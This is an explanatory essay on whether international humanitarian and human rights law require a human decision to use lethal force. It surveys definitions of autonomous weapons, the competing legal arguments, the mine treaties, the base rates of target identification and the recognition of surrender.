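# The human decision to shoot: legal safeguards and autonomous weapons

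## What the law asks of the person who shoots

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets by itself after a person switches it on. The simplest kinds are old (states agreed limits on sea mines in 1907), and governments have discussed newer ones at the United Nations since 2013. Much of that discussion is about law, because the rules on when one person may shoot another were developed for human shooters. It helps to understand what those rules require of a person before considering a machine in that role.

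Suppose a soldier is guarding a clearly marked checkpoint during a civil war. A car comes towards her at high speed, she orders the driver to stop, and he does not stop. He might be a suicide bomber, or he might be drunk, lost or driving with bad brakes. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) reports how 22 academics and practitioners analysed this case at a 2012 meeting hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. If the soldier knows that the driver is an enemy fighter, she may shoot him under the laws of war. If she knows that he is a civilian with no part in the fighting, the much stricter rules for policing apply. Often she will not know which he is. The experts broadly agreed that she must then escalate to lethal force in steps, trying a warning or other non-lethal means first where she can,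 but they could not agree which branch of law this duty comes from. She may still shoot to kill if she reasonably believes that the driver is an imminent threat to life.

The law requires the soldier to do four things in those few seconds. The treaties set out these requirements across many articles, and a lawyer might divide them differently.

The person who shoots has to identify the target. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that sets out many of the modern rules on attacks, armies may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The treaty covers international conflicts, but much of it also applies in civil wars as customary law. The shooter also has to weigh the harm to other people, who at a checkpoint might include passengers, a family in the next car, or someone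 selling fruit by the barrier. The treaty forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military gain.

Then she must hold fire if things change. The driver may brake, or get out with his hands up. Even an enemy fighter stops being a lawful target once he clearly surrenders, so long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. She must also answer for the shot afterwards, because commanders, investigators or a court may want to know what she saw and why she fired, and they need a person to ask. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write that any autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if someone can trace what it did back to the people behind it. Otherwise, nobody can establish whether those people or their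 state broke the law.

### Two bodies of law

How freely a soldier may shoot depends on which of two bodies of law applies. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and binds rebel groups as well as states. It consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary law. International human rights law protects people against abuse by the state in peacetime and, on the majority view, in wartime. It governs policing, including policing by soldiers.

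Human rights law restricts killing far more than humanitarian law does. Humanitarian law assumes that armies will attack each other, so it presumes that attacking an enemy fighter is necessary, and nobody has to show that he was dangerous at that moment. Police officers cannot rely on that presumption. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a non-binding standard, allows them to kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Another case at the 2012 meeting involved a fighter who was asleep and alone. Most of the experts did not think that policing rules governed force against fighters. On that view, soldiers could in principle kill him while he slept, whereas police who found a murder suspect asleep would have to arrest him.

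"Proportionality" also has different meanings in war and in policing. In war, it covers harm to civilians and their property but not the death of a lawful target. A police officer must also weigh the suspect's life, and must plan to avoid using force at all if possible. Human rights law also imposes a heavier duty to account for a killing afterwards, requiring an investigation at least whenever someone alleges that it was unlawful. Gaggioli's report lists this among the differences from humanitarian law.

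It is not always easy to tell whether the rules of war or human rights law governs a shooting. Fighters may hide in a rioting crowd, and the same troops may fight a battle in the morning and man a roadblock in the afternoon. So when someone argues that a machine could follow the law, it matters which law they mean. A weapon that could reliably tell a tank from a bus would go some way towards meeting the rules of war, but it would do very little of what human rights law requires of a police officer.

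### What makes a weapon autonomous

There are many definitions of autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the ICRC published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, defines them as weapons which, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Here, "engage" means to apply force to a target. This definition is about as close to a standard as the field has, and the US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words.

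Such a weapon works, roughly, by comparing sensor readings with a target profile that somebody has defined beforehand. The profile is a general pattern of readings that represents a kind of target. For a certain armoured vehicle, it might combine the vehicle's shape with its heat, speed or radar signature. Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors continuously measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or radio signals, depending on the weapon. When the readings fit the profile, a computer or just a fuse triggers the strike without anyone confirming the match.

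The weapon's sensors may misread the scene, or an enemy may deceive them. Even a perfect match with the target profile can lead to an unlawful strike, because the profile describes only what a military vehicle looks like to a sensor. Whether a given vehicle is a lawful target may depend on things that the weapon's sensors don't measure.

The profile describes a type of target, but the user does not choose which target of that type the weapon strikes. For example, a commander might launch a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Its profile is the radio emissions of one model of air-defence radar. She knows the model, the area and how many hours the drone can fly, but not which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit any. An enemy crew triggers the strike by switching on its radar, which could happen in ten minutes or in three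 hours, in an empty field or beside a clinic, so she cannot know who will be next to the radar.

Boulanin and colleagues attribute this to how the weapon is triggered. Its surroundings, not just the user's input, determine when it applies force, so people can decide to use force much further ahead, based on assumptions about what conditions will be like by then. The soldier at the checkpoint identifies the target and weighs whether to shoot while she looks at the car, but on the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander must do both before the weapon is activated, for every strike that might follow, over the whole area and time that it is active.

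Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries because they keep working when the enemy jams communications and can react faster than a person. So far, militaries have mostly used them in narrow settings. The ICRC says the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, and civilians are usually absent. Many of the systems stay fixed in one place, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can step in. Mines are the large exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries take an interest in swarms, AI for targeting and a wider range of targets.

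A weapon can fit this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine with a pressure plate fits because its sensor measures weight and its profile is anything heavy enough. A warship's close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles, also fits when it runs in automatic mode. The US Navy's Phalanx is an example.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complain that a definition this broad puts purely mechanical devices in the same class as the most sophisticated AI and, read literally, even includes combat dogs. Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the country say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood would keep a broad base definition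 and add details to suit the purpose, such as which functions are autonomous and whether the targets are people or objects. That seems sensible for scholars, but it is harder for diplomats, who need one text. In 2026 a UN group of government experts did settle on wording for lethal systems that is close to the American wording. However, the treaty talks ended that November with only a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

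### What falls outside the definition

Many of the weapons people call killer robots are not autonomous in this sense. A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is not autonomous when its crew watches a video feed from a ground station and chooses what to fire at and when. The crew's distance from the target does not change this.

Autonomous navigation does not count either. A cruise missile may steer itself for hundreds of kilometres, around hills and through bad weather, but a planner picked the coordinates it flies to. The ICRC treats "locking on" similarly, as when a pilot selects a tank and a small attack drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the video link. Lundgren and Wood argue that it is much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for the machine to find the target and hand the tracking to a person.

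The most important exclusion is decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person who must still order the strike. One such program might search intercepted calls and aerial photographs and give an officer a list of buildings, ranked by how likely each is to hold weapons. If the officer ignores the list, no strike follows from it.

The same machine can count as an autonomous weapon at one moment and not at another. Lundgren and Wood imagine armed drones that are sent out only to observe, until their human overseers switch them in mid-flight to a mode that allows strikes. It is therefore often more accurate to ask whether a weapon is working autonomously at a given moment than whether it is an autonomous weapon.

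Whether a system counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person still has to act before the strike, not on how much that person understands or how long they think. An officer who approves a program's suggestion after one glance is therefore not using an autonomous weapon, and a human has formally made the decision. That decision may still involve little human judgment, either because the officer cannot see how the program reached its suggestion or because the approval is a formality.

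A system is opaque when its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain what it does. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, makes systems more opaque, especially if the system keeps changing after activation. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

Nominal approval means that a person formally authorises the shot but lacks the time, information or freedom to judge it. Speed alone can cause this, and it weakens supervision in the same way. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, notes that systems like Phalanx may allow human control, but that people monitor and react far less well than the machine does.

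Lack of time and lack of understanding can occur separately. An officer may have two seconds to approve a target found by a simple, well-understood radar, or hours to consider a recommendation whose basis no one there can explain.

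## Whether the law requires a human decision or only assumes one

The people who wrote the laws of war assumed that humans would do the fighting, and they had no need to require it because there was no alternative. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) finds signs of this assumption in the texts. The Lieber Code, which the Union army used in the American Civil War, refers to "a man" whom a government arms and who takes "the soldier's oath of fidelity". One of the 1949 Geneva Conventions covers militias that answer to "a person responsible for his subordinates".

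Lawyers now disagree about what that implies. Suppose an old bylaw tells the town lamplighter to light the street lamps at dusk. An electric timer would do just as well, because the lamplighter was only a means of getting light. Suppose another bylaw gives anyone accused of theft a hearing before a magistrate. A machine that always reached the right verdict might still not satisfy it, because a hearing before a person may be part of what the bylaw promises. If the rules on attacks are like the first bylaw, an autonomous weapon is lawful whenever its users can rely on it to hit only what they may lawfully hit. If they are like the second, a weapon that reliable could still be unlawful because no person made the decision to attack.

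### The case for a requirement

The ICRC's argument starts with the people who have duties under the law. States and armed groups are abstractions that can act only through human beings, and some rules address those human beings directly. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take specified precautions.

The ICRC then points out that the same thing can be a lawful target at one time and not at another. A bridge may become a military objective because enemy troops are about to cross it, and stop being one by the evening. Such circumstances vary endlessly, so in the ICRC's view nobody can turn them into a formula beforehand, and somebody has to judge. It concludes that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and may not delegate this to a machine.

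In the ICRC's view, a commander must judge for herself whether an attack is lawful and whether the software is good enough for the job. The ICRC does not say that a person must pick out every target. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks, and a commander could still launch a radar-hunting drone after judging that all its possible strikes would be lawful.

But the fact that Article 57 addresses people does not prove that people must do all the judging it calls for, because people often use instruments to carry out their duties. A company's directors, for example, must keep proper accounts, but they may let a program do the sums. The ICRC's argument also depends on the claim that judging lawfulness cannot become a technical task like the sums. That may well be true, but it depends partly on what machines can do, so it could become less true as they improve.

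Earlier critics relied on the same kind of claim. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, wrote that autonomous weapons change the assumptions on which humanitarian law rests. He thought the rules on distinction and proportionality would permit them only in circumstances so rare that the weapons would be useless. But he left open whether programmers could one day make a weapon that followed those rules.

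States have given the ICRC's conclusion some support. In 2019 the UN group of government experts on these weapons found that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that their use complies with international law. In 2022, 70 states told the UN General Assembly in a joint statement that human beings must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". The United States and Britain joined the statement, although neither accepts that a person must approve each strike.

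They could do so because the wording does not say who must judge, when, or about what. An officer who spends a week planning a minefield exercises human judgement, and so does an engineer who tests a missile's target profile in a laboratory. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is partly why it wants a new treaty.

### A duty to decide case by case

Two Israeli law scholars have tried to justify requiring a human decision without relying on claims about how accurate machines are. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) treat a modern army as a kind of public authority and apply administrative law to it, the law on how officials may use their powers. They posted a first version as *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Lieblich (2016) set out the steps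 of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to a UN expert meeting in Geneva.

An official with the power to decide cases must actually consider each one. A housing officer may have a general policy of refusing late applications, but she should still read the letter from the man who was in hospital on the closing date. If she tells her staff to throw away late letters unopened, she has bound her discretion in advance, which administrative law forbids. Lieblich gives two reasons for this rule. It respects the person whose case it is, and it leads to better decisions over time, because nobody can foresee every complicated situation.

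Lieblich concedes that the rule applied to housing officers did not traditionally bind soldiers. The Lieber Code treated the enemy's citizens as part of the enemy, so nobody owed them individual consideration. But most wars today are between a state and an armed group, often in places where no government can protect the civilians. An advanced army that can decide whether those civilians live or die has a power over them that resembles a government's, and he argues that it therefore has a government's duties too. He also asks whether states would accept such treatment for their own citizens. A 1995 European Union directive had already given people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing.

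Lieblich finds support for the duty in Article 57 itself, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. He reads this as a duty to keep exercising discretion up to the last moment before firing. He argues that an autonomous weapon cannot do that for its user, because it follows rules fixed beforehand and cannot reflect on its own reasoning. Whoever deploys one has therefore given up that discretion in advance, as the housing officer did with the late letters.

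Lieblich anticipates several replies. One is that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software, but he thinks this confirms his complaint, since they did it long before anyone knew the particular case. Another is that the commander exercises discretion when she launches the weapon. He answers that if she cannot predict what the weapon will do, she has not really decided, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is probably too simple to follow the law in a complicated place. A third is that the weapon could be programmed to stop whenever a situation becomes too complex, but he argues that recognising complexity already takes discretion.

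A bullet cannot change course either, and nobody thinks bullets are unlawful for that reason. Lieblich replies that a bullet lands almost at once, so circumstances hardly have time to change, whereas an autonomous weapon might operate for hours.

In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, Bassok (2020) objects that this picture does not fit human soldiers. Orders are meant to spare soldiers from weighing the matter again. A soldier must refuse an order only if it is manifestly unlawful, and recognizing such an order does not take the careful balancing expected of a public official. Bassok adds that if military lawyers cleared every order in advance, Lieblich and Benvenisti could no longer distinguish the soldier from the machine.

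This seriously weakens the comparison, although somebody higher up still has to give the order. The treaty's support for the argument is also uncertain. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes the same words, "constant care", to require the people who design and use an autonomous system to make sure the system can take that care. The text allows either reading. Lieblich's case is also weaker for a battle between two regular armies in an empty desert, since the law has traditionally let soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of their status alone. He replies that even there, some discretion is needed to recognise those who are out of the fight.

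His conclusion also holds only as long as machines lack "true" discretion. He requires discretion, which he believes only human beings have, so strictly speaking he does not require a human being either.

### The case that the law only assumes a human

The US government rejects the idea that human control has legal value of its own. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He argued that the treaties aim to ensure that people use weapons in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Human control can help with that but should not be "an end in itself". Ney worried that new principles could stigmatise technology that would help armies follow the existing ones better.

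On this view, the law requires the people who use a weapon to use it lawfully. The ICRC also starts from people's duties, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They disagree about whether a commander can meet her duty by choosing a weapon whose attacks will reliably be lawful.

Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis before an attack but leaving open who or what performs it. He looks for support in the records of the conference that negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, where delegates argued about the phrase "those who plan or decide" because of its implications for rank. The Swiss feared that it would burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and delegates from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar worries. Most of the others wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have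 to decide. Jensen concludes that the law should ask for the best application possible, not just the best "humanly possible".

The records weaken any argument that rests on the phrase alone, but they don't show that the delegates were content for a machine to do the analysis, because nobody raised the possibility. Jensen also quotes another lawyer, Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's focus on human beings "merely a product of the history" of that law. That is true, but the same could be said of most legal rules, and a rule doesn't lapse just because circumstances have changed since it was written.

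Even if the law does not require a human decision to shoot, it still restricts autonomous weapons. Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, made this point in reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that a weapon that cannot meet the legal standards is already unlawful and needs no special ban.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics of autonomous weapons have misread both the law and the technology. The principle of distinction mostly regulates how people use weapons, so it makes little sense to say that a whole class of weapons violates it. A warship's anti-missile gun, for instance, does not need to tell a civilian from a soldier. The law also permits some attacks that will kill civilians. Wood grants that distinction limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons, but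 denies that it can support a blanket ban on those that exist or soon will.

Wood has a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, but he has less to say against the ICRC's narrower claim that a person must judge each use. If the law regulates uses, somebody has to decide whether a particular use, at a particular place and time, is lawful.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and disputes the idea that human judgement is valuable in itself. He criticises, among others, Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that a human being should decide "afresh" each time whether to use lethal force. Heller replies that critics like Heyns treat the weapon too much like a person. He argues that the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so whoever determined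 what kinds of people and objects it would attack made the decision to kill.

Heller also thinks that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and Heller cites decades of psychological research on how badly people judge under such conditions. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually follow humanitarian law better than human soldiers ever have. That is a forecast, but it is fair to compare the machine with real soldiers, because a soldier's judgement is no safeguard if he is too exhausted to exercise it.

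His first argument raises a harder question. The commander who launches the radar-hunting drone has decided to attack radars, but has she decided to destroy the particular radar that turns out to be beside a clinic? Heller would say that she has, because her instructions cover it. Lieblich would say that she has settled the case without looking at it. They disagree largely about whether a decision about a kind of target counts as a decision about each target of that kind.

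Heller proposes replacing "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners want, with "meaningful human certification", under which people would vouch for a weapon beforehand instead of controlling each use. Additional Protocol I already requires a similar step, since states must review new weapons before adopting them. But the review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, and the ICRC stresses that a weapon that passes can still make an unlawful attack in particular circumstances. Certification would therefore still leave a person to judge at launch whether the circumstances make the attack unlawful.

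Some writers accept that machines may one day obey the law better than people do, but still want a human to decide whether to shoot. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a human rights law journal, starts from the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier who finds an enemy fighter asleep may decide to leave him alone. The article argues that this capacity to do better than the law demands is central to how the law regulates war. Bassok reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that soldiers differ from machines because they have emotions, which can make a person refuse an order that lawyers have approved.

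That is a good reason to want people in the role. It is less convincing as a reading of existing law, because a soldier who always uses the full freedom the law gives him breaks no rule.

Saxon takes a position in between. He would require human reasoning where military necessity and humanity conflict, because respect for human dignity underlies the whole law of war. He would not require it for more automatic and instinctive behaviour, in which he includes close-quarters combat, because he reasons that little deliberation happens there anyway. Including close combat is a little surprising, since that is where a soldier is most likely to see an enemy's face or raised hands.

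### Mines as a precedent

States have long used weapons that go off without anyone choosing the victim. By 1907 navies were laying contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Hague Convention VIII of that year restricted these mines but did not ban them. Drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them, and anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose. The convention also forbade belligerents to lay mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, and required them to take precautions to protect peaceful shipping.

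A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and when it proved too weak, states adopted a stricter version in 1996. The new version required fences and monitoring around some minefields and limited how long certain mines could stay active. By 1997 a large majority of states had decided that such measures could not make anti-personnel mines acceptable, and they agreed to ban them. Mines that target vehicles remained lawful, with restrictions. The ban also excludes mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, even if the explosive is identical, because it covers only mines that a person triggers by touching or approaching them.

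At first sight, this history supports those who deny that the law requires a human decision. If the law had always required a person to choose each victim, the contact mine would have been unlawful in 1907, and states would have had no reason to regulate how long it stayed dangerous. They also would not have needed the separate 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which binds only the states that join it. The ICRC's reason for the ban also concerns the mines' effects, which remained indiscriminate despite years of restrictions.

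The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is even harder to reconcile with the view that the law requires a human decision. It bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area, but exempts a weapon with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each can "detect and engage a single target object". The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons covers munitions of this type. States therefore treated a bomb's ability to find its own target as one reason to allow it, since it would not blast everything in the area.

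Those who want a requirement can answer that all these rules make up for a missing decision. Nobody would need a fence around a mine, or a timer inside it, if a person were watching and choosing when it exploded. The 1996 protocol also applies several of the rules on attacks to the laying of a mine, so the person who lays it must make the judgements. Lieblich suggests that landmines may be indiscriminate because they bind discretion in advance. If so, comparing autonomous weapons to mines counts against both. He adds that a commander knows how limited a mine is and will be careful where she puts it, but she may be tempted to rely on the judgement of a weapon that seems intelligent.

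The landmine precedent seems to refute the strongest version of the requirement, in which existing law demands a new human decision for each target. It weakens the ICRC's version much less, because the soldier who lays a minefield must still judge whether it is lawful there, and the treaties limit the place, time and design so that his judgement has a chance of staying right. The history also shows that states can create a stricter rule for one class of weapon without first establishing that existing treaties imply it.

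### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons cite the Martens clause, which was written for cases the treaties do not cover. It first appeared in the preamble to the Hague rules of 1899 and is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate. Until states could agree on a more complete code, people in war would remain protected by principles that result from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Additional Protocol I repeats the idea in more modern words.

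At the least, the clause means that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, and that the older customary rules still apply. This reading is uncontroversial, but it adds little here because both sides already agree that humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons.

On a bolder reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law. The wording of the 1977 version gives this some support, since it lists them next to custom as things from which legal principles derive. If most people are appalled by the idea of a machine killing without human involvement, then on this reading their reaction could itself count towards making the practice unlawful. In 2019 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called machines with that power "morally repugnant". But he also said that international law should prohibit them, which suggests he didn't think it already did.

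The bolder reading has other difficulties. The clause applies only to cases that the treaties do not cover, and the rules on attacks do cover autonomous weapons, even if they leave open how much a person must decide. It is also unclear how a court would establish what the public conscience dictates when governments disagree. The clause has not settled such a question before. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in the law.

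The ICRC leaves the Martens clause out of the legal analysis in its paper, and most of its argument does not depend on the clause. The clause is more useful to a diplomat arguing for a new treaty than to a lawyer trying to prove that a particular weapon is already illegal.

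## Deciding who is a lawful target

A target must be lawful whether a person or a machine chooses it. The rule of distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. How the rule works depends on how the law defines each of these categories.

Combatants are the members of a state's armed forces, other than medical staff and chaplains, and their status alone makes them lawful targets. In civil wars, much the same rule applies to the fighters of an organised armed group. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, as summarised by Heller, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Shooting at soldiers meets all three conditions,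 as does carrying ammunition to front-line troops.

Soldiers are protected from attack when they are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. Article 41 of the protocol covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. A wound alone does not give protection, so a soldier who keeps firing with a shattered leg is still a lawful target.

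An object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel may therefore be a lawful target while troops are sleeping in it, but not after they have left.

The protocol's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt also covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Attackers do not need to be certain, but no treaty specifies how sure they must be. For the ICRC, the question is whether there are enough signs to warrant an attack in the conditions of the moment. Wood adds that the law judges soldiers on the information reasonably available to them. For example, an infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming,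 but a helicopter crew overhead may not.

### What a target profile can capture

These definitions mostly depend on what somebody is doing, for what purpose, and when, which makes them harder to program than descriptions of how people and things look. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for himself, he is only a thief and keeps his protection from attack, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is taking part in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does it. The theft could look the same on a security camera in both cases.

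Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons make too much of intention. He points out that the test in the 2009 guidance is the objective purpose of an act, not the state of mind of the person who does it. A man who shoots at soldiers is a lawful target whatever his reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that an autonomous weapon must read minds, but it helps less with the thief. Even the objective purpose of the theft depends on where the stolen weapons are going, and nobody watching him at the fence can see that.

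A sensor may also have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to aim his, although only the second is a lawful target. Vehicles can be just as hard to tell apart. Troops often drive ordinary utility trucks, so a weapon set to target those trucks may strike a family fleeing in the same model.

Warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars are easier because they are military objectives by nature. They contribute to the fighting all the time, so their status is unlikely to change between activation and the strike, and few civilian objects resemble them. A merchant ship, for example, is unlikely to set off a weapon triggered by the sound of one type of military submarine. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets of this kind. The user still has to know what else is in the area. Wood mentions anti-tank weapons that detect vehicles by sound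 or ground vibrations, and a bulldozer or tractor might set these off.

Wood is more optimistic than the ICRC about human targets, at least when two regular armies fight, because soldiers wear uniforms and software can recognise clothing. Where fighters dress like civilians, he would have the weapon hold fire until somebody aims a gun at its own side's troops or at people the law protects. This rule would not identify lookouts or people who lay roadside bombs, and he accepts that a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise.

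A weapon like that might follow the rule on doubt better than a nervous patrol does, but it would still make mistakes in some cases. Heller discusses an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He concedes that if the guns look real and nothing the mother shouts reveals that the children are playing, a person would be better than a machine at recognizing the game.

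### When fighters are rare

Even a system that seldom makes mistakes can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose that a town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters in ordinary clothes, and that a system scans everyone and flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of the civilians. It would flag 90 fighters and 99 civilians.

The system flags 90 of the 100 fighters and 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 99 people. About 52% of the 189 people it flags are therefore civilians. Yet it classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it almost 99% accurate.

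This happens because there are 99 civilians for every fighter, so a small share of the civilians is still a lot of people. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *t* the share of fighters that the system flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it flags, then the chance that a flagged person really is a fighter is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the town, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 0.009 / 0.0189, or about 48%. In a place where half of the 10,000 people are fighters, the same system would flag 4,500 fighters and 50 civilians, so only about 1% of those flagged would be civilians. To reduce the civilian share of those flagged in the town to one in ten, the system would have to flag about 0.1% of civilians instead of 1%.

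So a commander needs to know both a weapon's error rate and who is in the area to estimate how many civilians it is likely to hit. Heller cites a commercial system that recognises certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty, but a commander cannot work out from that figure how many of the armed people in a given valley are farmers. The error rates reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants, have the same limitation. In the imaginary town, a flag is wrong slightly more often than it is right. Such a flag can hardly remove the doubt about a person's status, so the presumption of civilian status should rule out firing on the flag alone.

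The sum does not show how any real weapon performs. Few commanders would scan a whole town and shoot at everyone the system flagged. A commander might send the weapon only where there was reason to expect fighters, which raises *p*. The commander might also require a second sign, such as gunfire. This removes most false alarms if the errors in the two signs are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a farmer with a rifle may cause a false alarm on both the camera and the radar.

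People can also mistake a common feature for evidence that a target is lawful. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, and killed dozens of civilians. Heller, drawing on work by the lawyer Peter Margulies, explains that the military mistook the hospital for a Taliban base. The military treated a distinctive arch on the building as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had the same type. Such arches are common in the region, so the arch was no evidence either way.

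The law is less clear when a commander knows the weapon's error rate and uses it anyway. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, such as a cleaner whose mop it misclassifies as a rifle. Wood argues that the commander would aim either weapon at the same military objective, and that if using the drone violates the principle of distinction, so must using the bomb, which cannot distinguish between people at all.

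Wood's argument depends on counting the whole raid as one attack on the building. The ICRC counts each person or object that an autonomous weapon selects and strikes as a separate attack. On that view, the drone attacks the cleaner, so it is harder to call her death a side effect of attacking something else. The treaty's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" does not settle which view is right. Wood's comparison is persuasive when the alternative is to bomb a military building with the same people inside. It does not apply to the town, where there is no building to aim at and the flagged people are the targets.

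### Recognising surrender

A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could still kill soldiers who had surrendered. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) examined this problem as a matter of ethics and left the legal question to others. He thought a machine might identify enemy soldiers well enough, for instance by looking for a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a gun. But a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet still fits that profile, so the machine would have to recognise what he is doing in order to spare him.

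In 2015, Sparrow expected recognizing surrender to remain hard for machines for decades. One of his reasons was that computers struggled to interpret a cluttered scene from a moving camera, in smoke or poor light. That reason is now weaker, because computer vision has improved a great deal. His other reason, that the signs of surrender vary with the place and the type of unit, has held up better. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out on top, whereas a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. On land, even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

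Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender requires recognising an intention. Some soldiers fake surrender in order to attack, which is a form of perfidy, the crime of abusing the enemy's trust in the law's protections. A drone cannot take prisoners, so if it always left when troops raised their hands, they could pick up their guns again once it had gone.

Wood and Heller both reply that the law does not require attackers to work out what a soldier is thinking. He has to express his surrender "clearly", and there are a few well-known ways to do so, such as dropping his weapon and raising his hands. Software can learn to recognise these. Heller adds that soldiers must honour the gesture even if they suspect a trick, until the person surrendering does something hostile. If that is right, the machine does not need to judge whether a surrender is sincere.

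That reply works less well for the wounded, who may be unable to make a clear gesture. The ICRC mentions soldiers who lie unconscious, wave incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. Wood answers that better sensors will improve recognition, and that some existing weapons can already recognise surrender. His evidence for the second claim is thin. He cites reports about South Korean sentry guns, which he says only "are claimed" to have this ability, and a fixed gun has an easier task than a drone over a village.

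Frightened people also misread surrender. Heller cites a 2012 experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, in which police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. When the researchers made the officers anxious, their errors almost doubled, and they shot nearly one in five of the surrendering suspects. The experiment supports the narrower point that fear makes people shoot too soon, but it did not test soldiers or machines.

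A machine has no life to protect, so Heller expects it to wait longer before firing. It could, but the people who program it decide whether it does. An army that is losing expensive drones might prefer them to fire early.

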